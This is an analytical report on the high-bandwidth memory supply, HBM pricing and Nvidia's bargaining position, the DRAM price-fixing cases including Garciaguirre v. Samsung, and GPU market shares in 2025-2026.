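AI chip designers can't swap one company's HBM for another's as easily as PC makers swap DDR5 modules, because advanced packaging joins the HBM stacks permanently to the processor. When packaging fails, the processor chips and the attached memory usually go to waste. Defects that appear later are also expensive, and SemiAnalysis reports that HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres.

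Designers therefore qualify each supplier's product, which means testing whether it works with their own processor at the required speed and temperature. Nvidia tested Samsung's HBM4 in two rounds, first using engineering samples and then, after these passed, using samples from Samsung's mass-production line. 陳 reported in November 2025 that the first result was due that month and the final one early in 2026. A supplier has to repeat the process for each new generation and each customer.

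Failing Nvidia's qualification, or passing it late, can be costly for a memory supplier. Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E took longer to qualify, and Samsung sold part of its output to other customers for around $200 a stack, while SK hynix charged about $350. Samsung had the factories and a working product, but it could not sell to the largest buyer without Nvidia's approval.

### Market shares in HBM

Counterpoint Research measures HBM shares by revenue. The last column of the table is calculated from its rounded figures.

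| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Q25 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,760 |
| 3Q25 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 4,110 |
| 4Q25 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 4,170 |
| 1Q26 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,250 |
| 2Q26 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,910 |

The index fell by about 850 points in a year but remained far above the late-2026 level of about 2,760 for DRAM as a whole. It cannot fall much further without a new supplier, because three companies of equal size would still score 3,333. China's CXMT is the most likely entrant. According to *High-Bandwidth Memory: The Critical Gaps in US Export Controls*, a February 2026 commentary in the online publication AI Frontiers, the three established makers controlled 97 percent of HBM wafer production, and the HBM that CXMT was developing was three to four years behind theirs.

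Samsung gained 12 points in the second quarter of 2026 alone. HBM4 can explain only part of the gain, because most HBM revenue that quarter still came from HBM3E, according to Counterpoint. Samsung also supplies AMD and Google, whose demand for AI chips was growing.

The latest breakdown by company is for the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, IT之家 reports that Counterpoint found HBM revenue nearly doubled while its share of all DRAM revenue fell. That comparison must be with a year earlier, because DRAM revenue grew by about 25 percent from the second quarter to the third, and HBM's share would have risen if its revenue had doubled in those three months. Epoch AI estimates that HBM revenue was $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 23 percent of the DRAM market. Twice that amount would be about 10 percent of the market a year later.

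### HBM4 and the orders for Rubin

Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs, is its first to use HBM4. Samsung tried to catch up with SK hynix by using a newer generation of DRAM in its HBM4 and making the base die on its own 4-nanometre foundry process. This was riskier than keeping the older DRAM, as SK hynix did, but it produced faster memory. The Korea Herald's *Speed over scale* gives its top speed as 11.7 gigabits a second per connection, compared with 8 in the industry standard.

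Early forecasts still favoured SK hynix. In late 2025 Counterpoint projected that SK hynix would have 54 percent of the HBM4 market in 2026, Samsung 28 percent and Micron 18 percent. In January, Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) reported that SK hynix had an even larger share of Nvidia's orders. The article's industry sources said the final tests had found no major problems.

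That account soon looked too favourable. In February, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that Samsung was ahead in the tests and that SK hynix was submitting new samples, though TrendForce still expected SK hynix to supply the most. The June edition of TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that Samsung had finished qualification first, while interface synchronisation problems had delayed SK hynix's mass production until the third quarter. TrendForce raised its forecast for Samsung's HBM4 shipments and cut SK hynix's sharply. It cut Micron's only slightly because Micron was concentrating on HBM3E.

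Estimates of the split still differed widely in June. Earlier that month, The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory* cited industry estimates that put SK hynix's share of Nvidia's HBM4 at 60 to 70 percent and Samsung's at 25 to 30 percent. These estimates probably described the orders Nvidia had placed, while TrendForce was forecasting what the makers could deliver. If SK hynix cannot ship two-thirds of the supply on time, its order is worth less, and Nvidia has good reason to buy more from Samsung in the meantime.

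The delay also affected HBM4 revenue. NOWnews' *全球最新DRAM市佔率三星拉開差距！研調點名南亞科表現突出* (2026) reports that Counterpoint saw shipments begin to rise in the third quarter, but The Korea Times reports that Counterpoint expected the Korean makers to begin supplying HBM4 in the fourth. The first deliveries were probably small. Counterpoint's Hwang now expects Samsung to have the largest share of the whole HBM market in 2027, and Samsung aims to double its HBM shipments that year.

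Rubin may have fallen behind schedule. In November, *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) reported that large-volume shipments might slip to the first half of 2027, possibly because of a shortage of HBM and low yields of the substrate, the board beneath the chip. *엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수* (권, 2026) reported that Nvidia said the same month that it had begun supplying Rubin systems to customers and was expanding production. Both accounts can be true if the first shipments were small.

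### The bottleneck moves from packaging to memory

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of chip components went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it starts with the number of chips of each type and works out the HBM they required:

HBM use in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

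Dividing by the packaging yield adds the memory lost in failed packages. Epoch AI counts memory as used about eight weeks before the finished chip is sold, and includes chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock.

To estimate total HBM supply, Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025, and its market share was 21 percent. This implies a market of about $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter. Epoch AI then checks its quarterly results against published annual totals of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

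The four designers' spending on components more than doubled:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Advanced packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Processor dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounted for almost $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The later share could be as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent if the errors in the cost estimates all pushed it the same way.

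Packaging was the first bottleneck. The four designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 by the end of 2025, and the designers' share of it fell to around 85 percent. Their share of HBM rose from 64 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 percent by the end of that year.

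HBM may have been scarcer in 2024 than the four designers' share suggests. Chinese companies were stockpiling it late that year, before a US ban on sales to China took effect, so much of the remaining 36 percent was not available to anyone else. The evidence of a shortage is stronger for the end of 2025, because the memory makers had also sold out.

Nvidia's share of global HBM use rose from about 45 percent in early 2024 to over 75 percent in late 2025. The annual averages, 46 percent for 2024 and 69 percent for 2025, are more reliable because the quarterly figures depend on how Epoch AI spreads Nvidia's year-end stock over the preceding months. TrendForce estimates 68 percent for 2025. Nvidia's newer chips carry much more memory, and the ban on sales to China left more for American buyers.

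HBM that has been built into chips may not yet be in use in data centres. Nvidia reportedly had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. At 141 gigabytes each, they contained about 99 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 340,000 B300s.

Epoch AI expects the shortage of HBM to last through 2027, by which time processor wafers may also be harder to get. The four designers used about a tenth of the most advanced wafers in 2025, but Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and AI chips will take up a larger share of that process's capacity. In November 2026 Counterpoint also named packaging, networking and electric power as likely constraints. More HBM would therefore raise AI chip production only until another input ran short.

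### How memory limits the number of chips

The number of AI chips that a given quantity of HBM can equip depends on the memory in each chip. One billion gigabytes would fill:

- about 7.1 million H200s, with 141 gigabytes each
- about 3.5 million B300s, with 288 gigabytes each
- just under 1 million Rubin Ultras, with the 1,024 gigabytes each that Nvidia had planned in 2025

If 5 percent of packages failed, the first two numbers would fall to about 6.7 million and 3.3 million.

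A B300 uses 2.04 times as much HBM as an H200, so a fixed supply of HBM is enough for fewer B300s, but each one is faster. When HBM is the only limit, switching from the H200 to the B300 increases total computing capacity only if each B300 does more than 2.04 times the work of an H200. The number of finished chips is therefore a poor guide to how much AI computing the HBM supply can support.

Nvidia can also equip more chips from the same supply by putting less memory in each. In August 2026 it reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for more eight-layer HBM4 for its Rubin chips (Wang 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). The 96 memory dies in eight 12-layer stacks would make 12 eight-layer stacks, so the same dies could equip 50 percent more chips, each with a third less memory. Shorter stacks are also easier to make and cool.

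With fewer layers in each memory stack, each chip can hold only a smaller model or fewer conversations. Its memory bandwidth need not fall, since bandwidth depends mainly on the number of stacks and the speed of their connections. Samsung and SK hynix plan to ship eight-layer HBM4 in volume from the second quarter of 2027, when Nvidia may also use less memory than planned in Rubin Ultra. *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was reassessing its memory strategy for Rubin Ultra.

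### Three sellers and one dominant buyer

HBM buyers are about as concentrated as HBM makers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia bought 69 percent of HBM, Google 8 percent, AMD 7 percent and Amazon 6 percent. The squares of these shares add up to about 4,900, slightly more than the sellers' HHI in any quarter of that year. High concentration among the makers therefore does not by itself show that they can dictate prices to Nvidia.

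Nvidia's bargaining position depends largely on how much spare capacity the memory makers have. Suppose each of the three can supply 40 units. If Nvidia needs 70, any two of them can meet the demand, so each has a reason to lower its price to avoid being left without an order. If Nvidia needs 110, it has to buy from all three, because any two can supply only 80. It then loses its main threat, which is to buy nothing from one of them, even though the number of suppliers hasn't changed.

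Nvidia's position has changed in much the same way. Samsung's HBM3E sold for about 30 percent less than SK hynix's. For HBM4, Samsung asked for the same price as SK hynix, and TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Supply About Two-Thirds of NVIDIA HBM4* (2026) reported that the two companies' prices would be similar. Demand had grown so much that Nvidia needed both suppliers. TrendForce expected Nvidia to buy from Micron as well, because no single supplier could provide enough.

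A missing memory stack costs Nvidia far more than the stack's price. Suppose an AI chip with eight stacks sells for $30,000. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia to raise AI server prices by more than 15%* puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75 percent, so the chip would bring in $22,500 after production costs. Nvidia loses that sum if it can't get the memory, so it would rather pay up to about $2,800 more per stack than leave the chip unsold. The gain from paying more is smaller if Nvidia can get the memory and sell the chip a few months later.

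Memory makers could sell conventional DRAM instead of HBM. A 12-layer HBM stack holds 36 gigabytes, or 288 gigabits. Because HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit, a maker gives up roughly 864 gigabits of conventional DRAM for each stack. That DRAM was worth about $360 to $420 at the average prices of late 2025 and about $1,640 a year later.

These values help explain why HBM prices fell while other DRAM prices rose sharply. SK hynix agreed on about $550 a stack for 2026, a good price at the time. Conventional DRAM then became about four times as expensive, and HBM contract prices did not keep up. Herald Business reports that HBM prices fell in the year to the second quarter of 2026 partly because HBM3E had become cheaper as it aged and HBM4, which would have raised the average, was late. The low prices therefore reflect the timing of contracts and products more than Nvidia's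 bargaining power in 2026.

SK hynix moved some capacity to conventional DRAM when its HBM4 was delayed. Memory makers can therefore carry out a threat to supply less HBM, at least in part. But they have reasons not to push the threat too far, since conventional DRAM prices may collapse again and a company that lets Nvidia down could lose orders for the next generation.

HBM prices have turned upward since the middle of 2026. In November Hwang said that they were catching up with those of conventional DRAM. According to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), Samsung was asking for more than $4 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, about three times the $1.50 it charged for HBM3E. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 121 percent that year, partly because more of the supply will be HBM4. Samsung's figure is an asking price reported in the press,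 and the final contract prices may be lower.

At $4.50 per gigabit, a 12-layer stack would cost about $1,300, less than the $1,640 of conventional DRAM that the maker gives up to make it. The memory in a chip with 288 gigabytes would cost about $10,400, compared with about $3,500 at $1.50 per gigabit. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that a whole B200 cost $6,400 to produce.

Nvidia is passing on at least some of the cost. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a Bloomberg report that prices for servers with Nvidia's AI chips would rise by more than 15 percent from early 2027, which would add about $450,000 to a $3 million rack. The increase alone does not show whether Nvidia's profit will fall, because the profit on each system, in dollars, falls only if costs rise by more than the price does.

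Early in 2026, Nvidia considered two speed grades for HBM4 to widen its choice of memory. Slower stacks could then go into cheaper Rubin systems instead of failing its tests. Custom chips from Google and Amazon also need HBM, so more competition among AI chip designers would not weaken the memory makers in the same way. If those companies take business from Nvidia, the memory makers will have more large customers to choose from.

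### Customers' offers to finance production

Epoch AI notes reports that major customers offered to fund new production lines for SK hynix and even to buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines it needs, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The reports do not establish that SK hynix accepted these offers.

Such offers make sense when a new line is worth more to the buyer than to the maker. Suppose a line costs $10 billion and would earn $12 billion, but the extra output would lower prices and cost the maker $4 billion on its existing sales. The maker would lose $2 billion overall, so it would not build the line. If a customer contributed $3 billion, the maker would gain $1 billion instead. Nvidia or a cloud company could afford this if the additional memory let it sell or use enough extra chips.

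Customer financing also shifts some of the risk of a slump from the memory maker to the customer. In return, the customer would probably expect a guaranteed share of the output, which would leave less for smaller chip designers. The total supply of HBM could then grow while access to it became more unequal.

More investment can do little to ease the shortage before 2028, when the main new fabs start production. Until then, makers can raise output mainly by converting existing lines or improving yields. Samsung planned to raise its capacity for the DRAM in HBM4 from 20,000 wafers a month to 150,000 by the end of 2026, partly by converting older lines. Megaobzor's *Samsung распродала всю память 2027 года выпуска* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that customers have already reserved all of the HBM Samsung expects to make in 2027.

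## The price-fixing cases against DRAM makers

Four DRAM makers, among them Samsung and the company now called SK hynix, pleaded guilty to fixing prices between 1999 and 2002. Buyers have since accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of colluding again. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over the price rise of 2016 to 2018. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over the current shortage to go ahead. Neither court decided whether the companies had colluded.

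### The cartel of 1999 to 2002

The US Department of Justice opened its investigation in 2002. Managers at competing DRAM makers had discussed prices in meetings and phone calls, agreed on what to charge large computer makers such as Dell, and compared sales to check that everyone kept to the agreement. Because prosecutors had this direct evidence, they did not have to infer a conspiracy from price movements. They charged Samsung on 13 October 2005 in *United States of America v. Samsung Electronics Company, Limited*.

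Samsung paid a fine of $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Infineon of Germany $160 million and Elpida of Japan $84 million, according to SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026). Several executives went to prison. The four fines total $729 million, while Saleem (2026), *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*, gives a total of $731 million. Fines on individual managers probably account for the difference.

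Micron had taken part too but paid no fine, because it cooperated with the investigation. The department's leniency programme spares the first company that confesses and helps convict the others. This makes cartels less stable, since every member has to worry that another will confess first.

Leniency does not protect a company from its customers' claims for damages. *Complaint for Damages Based on Cartwright Act, Unfair Competition, and Unjust Enrichment* (2009), a California complaint in the archive of the National Association of Attorneys General, is against Micron, Nanya, Elpida, NEC and others. It quotes Justice Department officials who called the cartel one of the largest ever discovered. Another civil case ended in a $345 million settlement in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Dodge DRAM Price Fixing Lawsuit* (2022).

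In May 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers a total of €331 million for the same cartel, which it said began in 1998. Samsung's fine of about €146 million was the largest. Micron again paid nothing, because it had reported the cartel to the Commission.

### Agreement and conscious parallelism

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, not high prices themselves. If the owner of one petrol station raises its price and the owner of the station across the road sees the new sign and does the same, neither has broken the law. If they agreed on the increase by phone, they have committed a crime, even though drivers pay the same price either way.

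Companies can legally charge similar prices if they haven't agreed to do so, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Each company anticipates how its rivals will react to what it does and ends up acting much as they do. A court could prevent this only by ordering companies to ignore their competitors or by setting prices itself, and American courts do neither.

Buyers who have no direct evidence of an agreement need to show more than parallel behaviour. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2022) explains that they often add "plus factors", facts that make a conspiracy plausible and not merely possible. One example is a decision that would be reckless unless the company knew its rivals would do the same.

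The best evidence of an agreement is usually in the companies' own files, but American courts generally let buyers demand those files only after their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. This makes the cases harder for buyers, because since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a complaint about parallel behaviour has had to contain enough facts to suggest an agreement.

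### The class actions over the 2016 to 2018 price rise

In spring 2018, buyers of products containing DRAM sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in federal court in Northern California. Sortor (2018) reported on one of the suits, *Jones v. Micron Technology*, soon after it began. The buyers alleged that the three makers had held back supply from 2016 to 2018 and used public statements to signal their restraint to one another. They also pointed to the guilty pleas from the earlier cartel.

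Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the claims on 3 September 2019, and the buyers filed an amended complaint that October, according to Micron's lawyers at Simpson Thacher (2022). He dismissed the case again in 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Win Antitrust Appeal Over DRAM Prices* (2022) summarises his reasoning that a conspiracy was no more plausible than similar companies in a concentrated market choosing similar strategies.

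The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed on 7 March 2022, in *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2022). The judges considered eight plus factors, individually and then together, and found them insufficient. They thought "lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior" the more likely explanation for the companies' actions.

The companies' public statements to investors did not help the buyers' case, because a listed company has ordinary reasons to tell its shareholders how much it plans to produce, even if its competitors are listening. The court also gave almost no weight to meetings at trade conferences, because the buyers had not identified what the companies exchanged there.

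The order of events also mattered. In the buyers' account, one market leader moved first and the others followed. The leader took little risk by acting alone, because it could have reversed course if the others had not followed. The followers already knew what the leader had done, so they did not need a secret promise.

The buyers asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and it declined in May 2022 (Simpson 2022, *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers*). Companies that had bought DRAM directly from the makers then dropped their own appeal, according to *Making History*, by Samsung's lawyers at O'Melveny. The law firm Hagens Berman had brought another class action against the three makers in 2021 (*Class Action Complaint*). The docket number on the 2022 opinion belongs to the 2018 case, although Tom's Hardware took the ruling to be about the 2021 suit.

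The makers won because the complaint was too weak to proceed. The case ended before the buyers could search the makers' files, so the ruling is not evidence that the files contained nothing incriminating.

### *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*

On 25 June 2026, 14 consumers and three small computer businesses sued the same three companies in the same court. They want to represent everyone who bought a product containing conventional DRAM. Federal law generally allows only direct buyers to claim damages, so the plaintiffs added claims under the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin.

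The complaint alleges a continuing conspiracy since October 2022. The plaintiffs say the companies first cut production, then used a joint move to HBM as a pretext for keeping other DRAM scarce. They point out that none of the three meaningfully expanded conventional DRAM production, although its price rose by 697 percent. News reports differ on how long the increase took. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), the fullest account of the court's ruling, gives 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* gives four years for a rise of roughly 700 percent.

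The plaintiffs argue that such high prices should have led at least one maker to increase supply to win customers from the other two. VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers’ attempt to dismiss lawsuit* also reports that they think no newcomer could fill the gap, because a fab costs tens of billions of dollars, the established makers have decades of trade secrets, and US export controls keep current equipment from Chinese producers.

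The companies asked the court to dismiss the suit in September, calling it a "repackaged version" of the earlier suit that had failed (Varona, *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*, 2026). They argued that each of them pursued its own profit because HBM paid better and AI demand was booming, and that companies facing the same market pressures could be expected to respond alike (Tom's Hardware, *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*).

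Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on 14 November 2026. At this stage, she had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every innocent explanation. The middle column of the table includes the companies' arguments and other possible explanations.

| Allegation | Possible reason without an agreement | Judge Wise's assessment |
|---|---|---|
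| Production cuts from late 2022 to April 2023 | Demand had collapsed | Parallel, although Samsung acted about four and a half months after the others |
| Shift of capacity to HBM | HBM was more profitable when the shift began | Parallel, but not enough by itself |
| Decisions to end DDR4, all between April and June 2025 | Chinese makers were expanding in older DRAM | Supports the plaintiffs; the makers had not adequately explained the timing |
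| End of DDR3 production | Demand was moving to newer products | Set aside, because Micron kept making DDR3 |
| Long-term contracts for HBM, but refusals to sign them for conventional DRAM | Sellers expected conventional prices to keep rising | Supports the plaintiffs |
| Delayed or halted fabs | Makers feared another slump | Supports the plaintiffs |
| Closure of Crucial, Micron's consumer brand | Data centres paid more | Supports the plaintiffs |
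| Nearly identical questions to customers from January 2026 | Sellers wanted to detect hoarding in a shortage | Strongly supports the plaintiffs |
| Statements to investors and conference meetings | Ordinary business | Did not help the plaintiffs |

Wise gave several reasons why the case differed from the earlier one. Infobae's *Una jueza dejó avanzar la demanda contra Samsung, SK Hynix y Micron* (2026) reports that SK hynix and Micron, the smaller companies, had made the riskiest cuts first. A small company that cuts output alone loses sales and has less influence on the price. Many of the later decisions were also hard to undo. A maker can restart an idle production line within months, but it cannot quickly build a fab it had decided against or revive a brand it closed.

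The companies had quoted the late Judge Richard Posner's remark that competitors in concentrated markets watch each other like hawks. Wise answered in her order that the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation" (The Vanguard USA, *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*, 2026). She also considered the guilty pleas relevant, though the companies had argued that they were too old to matter.

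The companies' formal answers are due by 7 December 2026, and Wise has set the first case management conference for 12 January 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may represent all buyers. The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction and triple damages, but even a quick victory would probably do little to increase supply before the main new fabs open in 2028.

### Investigations in South Korea and China

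South Korean prosecutors have opened a case in which the DRAM makers may be victims. In July 2026 they searched the Korean offices of Montage Technology of China, Renesas of Japan and Rambus of the United States. These companies make memory interface chips, which manage the flow of data between a server's processor and its memory modules. Prosecutors suspect the three companies of coordinating the prices they charged Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to ETtoday's *晶片巨頭集體翻車？中美日3家公司遭南韓檢方搜索* (2026).

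The three suppliers had 93.4 percent of this market in 2024, with shares of 36.8, 36 and 20.5 percent. Those shares add about 3,070 points to the market's HHI, more than the three large DRAM makers add to the HHI for DRAM. Montage has said that it operates lawfully and will cooperate.

Chinese competition officials investigated the DRAM makers during the previous boom and visited the Chinese offices of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in May 2018.

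### Why three companies can collude more easily than nine

Members of a cartel are tempted to cheat by charging slightly less than the agreed price. A member that does so can take customers from all the others, but it risks a price war that ends the cartel's profits. Economists model this as a repeated game to work out when the threat of a price war is enough to prevent cheating.

In the simplest version, n companies make the same product at the same cost. Each sets its price once per period, and buyers go to the cheapest seller. If all the companies charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of Π per period, or Π/n each. A company that undercuts the others earns almost all of Π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and nobody makes a profit after that.

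The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth to a company today. Collusion that lasts forever is worth (Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or Π/(n(1 − δ)), to each company. Cheating is worth Π. Companies keep to the agreement if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three companies and 0.89 for nine. A company in a group of three already receives a third of the profit, so cheating triples its profit for one period. In a group of nine, cheating multiplies a company's profit by nine.

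At an interest rate of 10 percent, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today, so δ is 0.91 and even nine companies could collude. This fits the history of the first cartel. The number of companies matters more when cheating is hard to detect. If the others need t years to notice a secret price cut, the condition becomes δᵗ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three companies could then sustain collusion with a delay of up to just over four years, but nine could do so only with a delay of up to about 15 months.

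Booms make cheating more attractive. If this year's profits are four times the normal level and will return to normal next year, a cheater takes a larger share of this year's high profits and gives up only normal profits later. For three companies, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.89, the same as for nine companies in normal times. A conspiracy that survived the price rise of 2025 and 2026 would therefore have been under considerable strain, unless its members expected the boom to last.

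The model assumes that companies are equal, no competitor enters, everyone sees each price cut after one period, and any company can supply the entire market. The last assumption fits the DRAM market in 2026 least well. A maker whose fabs are full can't take its rivals' customers by lowering its price, and rivals with full fabs can't punish it by increasing supply.

To cheat, a DRAM maker would have to build more capacity. Its rivals would see the construction years before the first chips arrived and could start fabs of their own, and this early detection makes restraint easier to maintain. But the formula only shows whether cheating is profitable. Three companies could sustain the same high prices by watching one another, without any agreement, so meeting the condition does not prove that they broke the law.

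### What evidence would show collusion

The production cuts of 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence of price-fixing by themselves. AI demand can't explain them, but the slump gave each company a reason to cut even if the others did not. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if internal messages showed that SK hynix and Micron had cut output only after Samsung promised to follow.

The initial move to HBM is also easy to explain, because HBM paid better. By 2026, however, a wafer of conventional DRAM earned far more than a wafer of HBM, so continuing to favour HBM had become expensive. Existing contracts and the fear of losing Nvidia's future orders are plausible reasons why DRAM makers still favoured it. SK hynix also moved some capacity back to conventional DRAM when its HBM4 was late, which a strict agreement to keep conventional DRAM scarce would have ruled out.

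The failure to build fabs is harder to judge because the three companies had different incentives. Suppose the industry sells 100 units at $1 each and a new fab would add 10 units. With a price elasticity of 0.5, the price would fall to about 83 cents. The new units would bring in about $8.30, but a company with 38 percent of the market would lose about $6.60 on its existing sales, while one with 21 percent would lose about $3.60. If the new units cost $3 in total to make, including the fab, the larger company would lose about $1.30 overall and the smaller one would gain about $1.70.

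On these assumptions, Samsung would have a reason not to build a fab even without an agreement, but Micron would not. Micron's investment plans from 2023 to 2025 are therefore particularly informative. Evidence that managers rejected a fab because they feared another slump would support the companies' account. Evidence that managers expected a fab to be profitable but dropped it after contact with a competitor would support the plaintiffs.

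Samsung and SK hynix have since announced a government-backed investment plan that includes 800 trillion won for four new factories in South Korea, according to The Decoder's *Samsung and SK Hynix plan $590 billion chip investment*. The plan makes a permanent agreement to restrict capacity less likely. But it does not explain why the companies had not expanded earlier, and managers who knew lawsuits were coming might have behaved differently than before.

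The evidence on long-term contracts is mixed. The plaintiffs cite reports that Samsung and SK hynix refused to sign them with large buyers of conventional DRAM. But Micron said in June that it had signed 16 with data-centre, consumer and car customers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge. Such contracts were widespread by the end of 2026, so any common refusal to sign them had ended by then, though it might have existed earlier.

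Shifts in market share are some evidence against collusion. Cartels often try to keep their members' shares stable, but SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell sharply until mid-2026 and then partly recovered. The companies could still have agreed to limit capacity while competing over prices and customers, which revenue shares would not reveal. Production and investment records would be more useful for detecting such an agreement.

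The allegation about customer questions may be the easiest to test. A shortage gives every seller a reason to check whether buyers are hoarding, but it doesn't explain why three companies would use almost the same wording. They might have copied a form that a customer passed on, or used the same outside adviser. Drafts and emails from late 2025 should show where the wording came from. If one company sent its questions to another, that would be evidence of contact between competitors, but the plaintiffs would still have to connect it to an agreement to restrict supply.

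If there was a conspiracy, the leniency programme gives each company a reason to confess before the others do, as Micron did in the first case. That incentive grows as the plaintiffs gain access to internal documents. If all three stay silent, that would be modest evidence in their favour, but companies that expected to win would also stay silent even if they had conspired.

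## Nvidia, AMD and Intel in graphics and AI chips

DRAM from different makers is usually interchangeable, but GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel come with their makers' own software and suit particular jobs. The three companies therefore compete in several markets with different leaders. Intel supplies most of the GPUs in PCs, while Nvidia supplies about nine in ten desktop graphics cards and roughly two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. About 75% of Nvidia's revenue is left after production costs, so its margin adds more to the price of an AI chip than memory does.

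### Three markets with different leaders

The first two rows of the table use Jon Peddie Research's unit counts. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* ranks AI chip designers by the computing capacity they shipped, in H100-equivalents.

| Market | Nvidia | AMD | Intel | Others | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC GPUs, 2Q26 (units) | 23% | 21% | 56% | | 4,110 |
| Desktop graphics cards, 2Q26 (units) | 90% | 8% | 2% | | 8,170 |
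| AI chips, 4Q25 (computing capacity) | 66% | 5% | not ranked | Google 22%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | 4,820 |

All three markets score far above the US threshold of 1,800. PC GPUs and AI chips have fairly similar scores, even though Intel leads the first market and does not appear in the second.

The PC count includes the GPUs built into processors, so a gaming laptop with an Intel processor and a separate Nvidia GPU adds one unit to each company's total. GPUs therefore outnumber PCs, by about 118 to 100 in the third quarter of 2026. AMD's share rose from 14 to 21 percent in the year to the second quarter as it sold more PC processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* (2026). In the third quarter, Intel gained 2.6 percentage points and AMD and Nvidia each lost about 1.3, according to IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3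 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026). Intel's share was then close to 59 percent.

Nvidia's share of desktop graphics cards has been high for years but has varied. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026) puts it at 84 percent at the end of 2024 and 94 percent a year later, while AMD's share fell from 15 percent to 5. AMD has since recovered a little: in the third quarter of 2026 it gained 0.65 percentage points and Intel gained 0.05, while Nvidia lost 0.7, according to IT之家's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026). Those changes lower the HHI by only about 100 points.

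The graphics card market is also shrinking. Shipments fell by 9.9 percent in the third quarter, to 11.2 million cards, partly because prices rose and AI data centres took memory and other parts that card makers needed. Shipments of GPU boards for data centres grew by 29 percent over the same period. eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* (2026) cites a forecast of 33.6 million cards in 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025.

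### Estimating shares of AI computing capacity

Epoch AI put Nvidia at 65 percent of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 and Google at 18 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100 and multiplying the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

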